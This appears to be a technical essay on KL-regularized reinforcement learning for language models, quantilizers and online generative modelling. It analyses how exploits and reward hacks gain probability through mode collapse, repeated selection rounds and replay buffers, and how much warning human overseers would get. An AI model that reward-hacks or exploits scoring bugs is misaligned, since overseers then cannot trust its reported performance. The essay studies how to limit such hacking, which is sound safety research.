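Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often makes a model better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls this a central paradox of the method. Dymetman notes that the many-attempt success rate sometimes falls below the base model's.

The tilted distribution can't cause such a fall. Under pass/fail scoring, tilting never lowers a problem's pass rate s, and the chance of at least one pass in k attempts, 1 − (1 − s)^k, rises with s. A model that does worse than its base model over many attempts at a problem it trained on therefore does not match the tilted distribution.

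*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target itself is narrow. This is clearly right for graded scores. At β = 0.001, an output that scores 0.01 points more than an equally common rival becomes about 22,000 times as likely. For equal scores, the paper argues that tilting preserves the base model's preferences. If one correct answer has a base probability of 9% and the only other has 1%, the target approaches 90% and 10% as β shrinks, and no value of β makes the rarer answer as likely as the other. But in this case tilting only fails to add variety among the correct answers and doesn't reduce what was already there.

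Plain gradient steps favor the common answer more than this target does. Suppose the model chooses among the same two correct answers and a wrong one that starts at 90%, with a separate adjustable logit (log probability, up to normalization) for each. The gradient of the expected score raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio of the common answer to the rarer one grows. By the time the model passes 99% of the time, the ratio has risen from 9:1 to about 240:1. The rarer answer has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, and further training nearly eliminates it.

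Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected score, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes it to the learning rule, which reinforces an above-average action every time it appears. The post proposes comparing each result with the prediction for that same action, so that reinforcement stops once the prediction is right. The three-answer example depends on both the objective and the learning rule. A KL penalty would restore the ratio to 9:1, because the penalized objective has only one optimum.

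Training does find that optimum in a small enough problem. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* tested GRPO on 100 actions with two separate rewarded regions, and GRPO covered both regions at every positive penalty strength.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained language models from two families with five recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen–Shannon divergence penalty. Accuracy and variety eventually collapsed under every recipe. They attribute the collapse to training that concentrates on a single solution strategy, and prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent that concentration when the reward gap between strategies is large enough relative to β.

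The theorem gives each strategy a single reward. If two equally common strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time, the theorem implies that the better one becomes about 150 times as likely as the other at β = 0.02. Exact tilting of individual outputs would favour it by only 9 to 8, because tilting keeps the successful outputs of both. So the theorem fits a learner that can make a whole strategy more or less likely but can't favour its successful outputs over its failures. A network may well behave this way over a short stretch of training, but the tilted target doesn't have this property.

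### Targets that a network can't reach

Another explanation, from Dymetman, is that the network can't represent the target. In a toy example, a sequence has three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the third. It can still pass reliably by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, the best policy found in training put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 and below, the best policy put nearly all its probability on 000.

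The base model passed about 35% of the time, so exact conditioning would have kept every density ratio at or below 2.9. But the collapsed policy made 000 more than five times as likely as the base model did. A pass/fail score plus a KL penalty therefore guarantees the 1/q limit only if the network can represent the optimum and training reaches it.

Programs may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and an estimate that is right on average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ways of applying the penalty. Subtracting the sampled log ratio from the reward gives the correct push on average. Putting the same quantity directly into the training loss gives an average push of zero,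 so the penalty only adds noise, and some runs became unstable.

GRPO puts a different estimate of the KL divergence into the loss. Its gradient is also biased, though training with it stayed stable. For a single token, the average gradient is that of KL(p‖π), which agrees with Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of GRPO's actual target. When Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the version with an unbiased gradient performed better on both mathematics and unfamiliar science questions.

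A stronger penalty also does not reliably restore behavior lost in training. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence between the policy and the base model in both directions. Raising β reduced KL(π‖p), the quantity in the penalty, sharply. KL(p‖π), which is large when the policy has dropped things the base model does, fell much more slowly.

Loss of variety has a mixed effect on hidden harm. It breaks the density-ratio limit, but gradient steps favour successes that are already common over rare exploits. If the running example used a pass mark of 1, giving the good output and the exploit the same reward, plain gradient training would concentrate on the good output. The danger is greater when the most common way to pass is a cheat.

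Methods that restore variety can be worse in this respect. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare outputs until all the good outputs are equally likely under the target. With the pass mark at 1, the exploit would then have a probability of 50%, and the expected hidden cost would be 500,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability, which would have the same effect. Both methods are reasonable when every passing output really is good, as in a search for varied molecules with a reliable test.

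### Recipes with a weak penalty or none

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training without it (β = 0) as a common approach for tasks with checkable answers. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics reasoning, dropped the penalty because the trained model and its reference wouldn't both fit in the memory of two H100 chips.

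Comparisons of penalty settings have given mixed results. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that GRPO with β = 0.04 collapsed later but reached much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which trains with varied prompts. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO's errors increase during training when reward came only at the end. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the penalty preserves variety and helps a capable base model generalize, but limits how much a weak one can improve.

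Some of the remaining penalties are tiny. *Target Policy Optimization* used β = 0.001 for one of its language-model tasks. For a pass/fail score, this makes the earlier limit of exp(1/β) on the density ratio about 10^434, which is too large to have any practical effect.

A policy trained without a KL penalty can still stay near its base, because developers rarely train to convergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* gives this as a reason for still modelling such training with the KL-regularized formula. The assumption is fair for average behaviour, but stopping early doesn't cap the density ratio of a rare output.

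### When the winners become the new base

A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio covers only one round of selection. If a developer trains a model on the top tenth of outputs and then quantilizes the new model by the same score and fraction, the second round selects the top hundredth of the original distribution. After k rounds, the cap is (1/q)^k.

In the running example with q = 0.1, the exploit's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 in the first round, then grows tenfold in each later round. After six rounds, the exploit is the only output. The mean score gives little early warning. It is 1.00 after the first round and only 1.19 after the fourth, when the expected hidden cost has already reached 10,000. Every round still satisfies the quantilizer's guarantee that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q = 10 times that of the round before.

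With a fixed threshold, conditioning again changes nothing once every output passes, so the cap on the density ratio stays at 1/q, where q is the original pass rate. A fixed threshold is therefore safer over repeated rounds, provided that nobody raises it, even though a fixed fraction is safer on a single hard task because it limits the density ratio.

Exponential tilting compounds too. Multiplying by exp(R/β) k times is the same as multiplying by exp(kR/β) once, so k rounds at temperature β have the same effect as one round at β/k. At β = 10, a single round gives the exploit a probability of 0.0007%. The probability rises to 2% after five rounds, 52% after seven and 99.8% after ten.

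This compounding happens only if each round penalizes divergence from the previous policy. If the original base remains the reference, the optimum stays the same no matter how long training lasts. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes objectives with a moving reference, and *Target Policy Optimization* notes that some repeated versions of GRPO also use the current policy as the reference. A moving penalty can stabilize each step, but β then controls how fast the policy moves away from the base without limiting how far it can go.

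A developer can have both by using two penalties, one with weight β₀ from the original base and one with weight β₁ from the previous policy. Each round's optimum is then

π_new(x) ∝ p(x)^a × π_old(x)^(1−a) × exp(R(x)/(β₀ + β₁)), with a = β₀/(β₀ + β₁).

Repeated rounds approach a single tilt at temperature β₀ and never go past it. (For a quantilizer, the equivalent is a total allowance. A developer who will accept 100 times the base harm can afford two rounds at q = 0.1, or ten at about 0.63.)

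### Online generative modelling

Marks's proposal in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* also relies on repeated selection. It starts with a decision transformer trained on people's attempts at a task. The agent then records its own attempts and keeps training on them alongside the old ones. If the target is a percentile, such as the top 5% of recent scores, the requested score rises as the agent improves.

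The aim is to exceed the best human performance while keeping the safety of imitation. Marks expects new behaviour, including bad behaviour, to appear slowly and hesitantly, which would give people time to object. The model changes because its samples are selected. As one commenter pointed out, a model trained on its own unfiltered samples, including imagined results, would on average not change.

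Another commenter expected no such delay, arguing that a large model learns how its environment works and that one surprise can be enough to change its plans. Similarly, a mouse that once finds food in a new arm of a maze may go straight there next time. Suppose that scores have followed a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and one hacked episode scores 10,000. The sensible conclusion is that the bell curve was wrong and that far higher scores are possible. The model's estimate of a top-5% score then rises sharply towards 10,000, and its behaviour changes at once. The commenter added that a model with language skills might not need to find the exploit by chance, because it could read about it.

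Marks replied that if the buffer holds 10,000 past episodes and one is a hack, the top 5% consists of 500 episodes, 499 of them honest. A model that always hacked when asked for a top-5% score would predict those 499 very badly, so training should raise the probability of hacking only slightly. Marks also pointed out that a program computes the target from the buffer, so the model's own beliefs about possible scores don't affect it.

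The count is right for an accurate model and also shows how long the delay lasts. The agent hacks in one episode out of 500, or 0.2%. If its next 10,000 episodes replace the buffer, they include about 20 hacks, which make up 4% of the new top 500. The following buffer has about 400 hacks, or 80% of the top 500, so the agent then hacks 80% of the time, and one buffer later it hacks every time. People therefore see about 420 hacked episodes before hacking becomes the norm, which helps them notice the problem only if they can recognize a hack.

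Exponential weighting is an exception where the commenter is right, as Marks largely concedes. At β = 15, the episode that scored 10,000 outweighs an ordinary one by a factor of e^660, so it dominates immediately. The commenter's doubts also apply to any network that generalizes from one example more strongly than the count justifies. Marks proposed experiments that could settle this, such as testing whether an agent discovers a known bug in the video game Q*bert that gives unlimited points, and how abruptly the agent starts to use the bug.

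As a further safeguard, Marks suggests making the original human data a fixed share of every training set, for example 50%. The table applies this to the running example, where the agent picks from the top tenth of what it has learned and its choices make up the rest of the next training set.

| Round | Exploit's probability, no human data kept | 50% human data | 95% human data |
|---|---|---|---|
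| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 6 | 100% | 3.5% | 0.002% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0.002% |

Using half human data delays the exploit by three rounds. The exploit's share still grows about fivefold each round, because selection multiplies it by ten and dilution only halves it. The agent's density ratio stays bounded permanently only if the human share h exceeds 1 − q. The bound is then h/(q + h − 1), which is 19 for the last column. But an agent that learns so little from its own attempts will hardly surpass people, and surpassing them was the reason for letting it learn online.

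### Distilling a quantilizer

Quantilizing by sampling takes about 1/q draws for every answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that training a model to give such answers directly can also require many draws. They consider learners that can explore only by drawing samples from models. In the worst case, and up to constant factors, such a learner needs at least as many draws as the smaller of the target's largest density ratio and exp(R_max/β), where scores run from 0 to R_max. If one output in a million passes and β is 0.04, that is about a million draws. Training requires these draws only once, rather than at every request.

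Distillation means training a model to imitate the quantilizer's outputs, as Carey did with demonstrations. The distilled model loses the exact guarantee for the same reason that a learned base distribution does. In the running example, the exact 0.1-quantilizer returns the exploit once in 100,000 times. If a distilled model returned it once in 1,000 times, its training loss would be only about 0.001 nats worse, but its expected hidden cost would be 1,000 instead of 10. In the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

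Sampling a little at the end can restore the cap. Let m(x) be the distilled model's probability for output x. A program draws one output, accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/(q m(x))),

and otherwise returns nothing. It then returns x with probability min(m(x), p(x)/q), which never exceeds the quantilizer's limit. In the example, it accepts the exploit only 1% of the time, which brings the exploit back to one in 100,000, and it always accepts the good output.

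Long texts are harder because small excesses add up. If the distilled model's probability exceeds the cap by 0.01 nats per token, the excess over 500 tokens is 5 nats, and the program rejects more than 99% of such texts, including good ones. The program also has to run the base model alongside the distilled one, the same overhead that led *Aryabhata 2* to drop its penalty.
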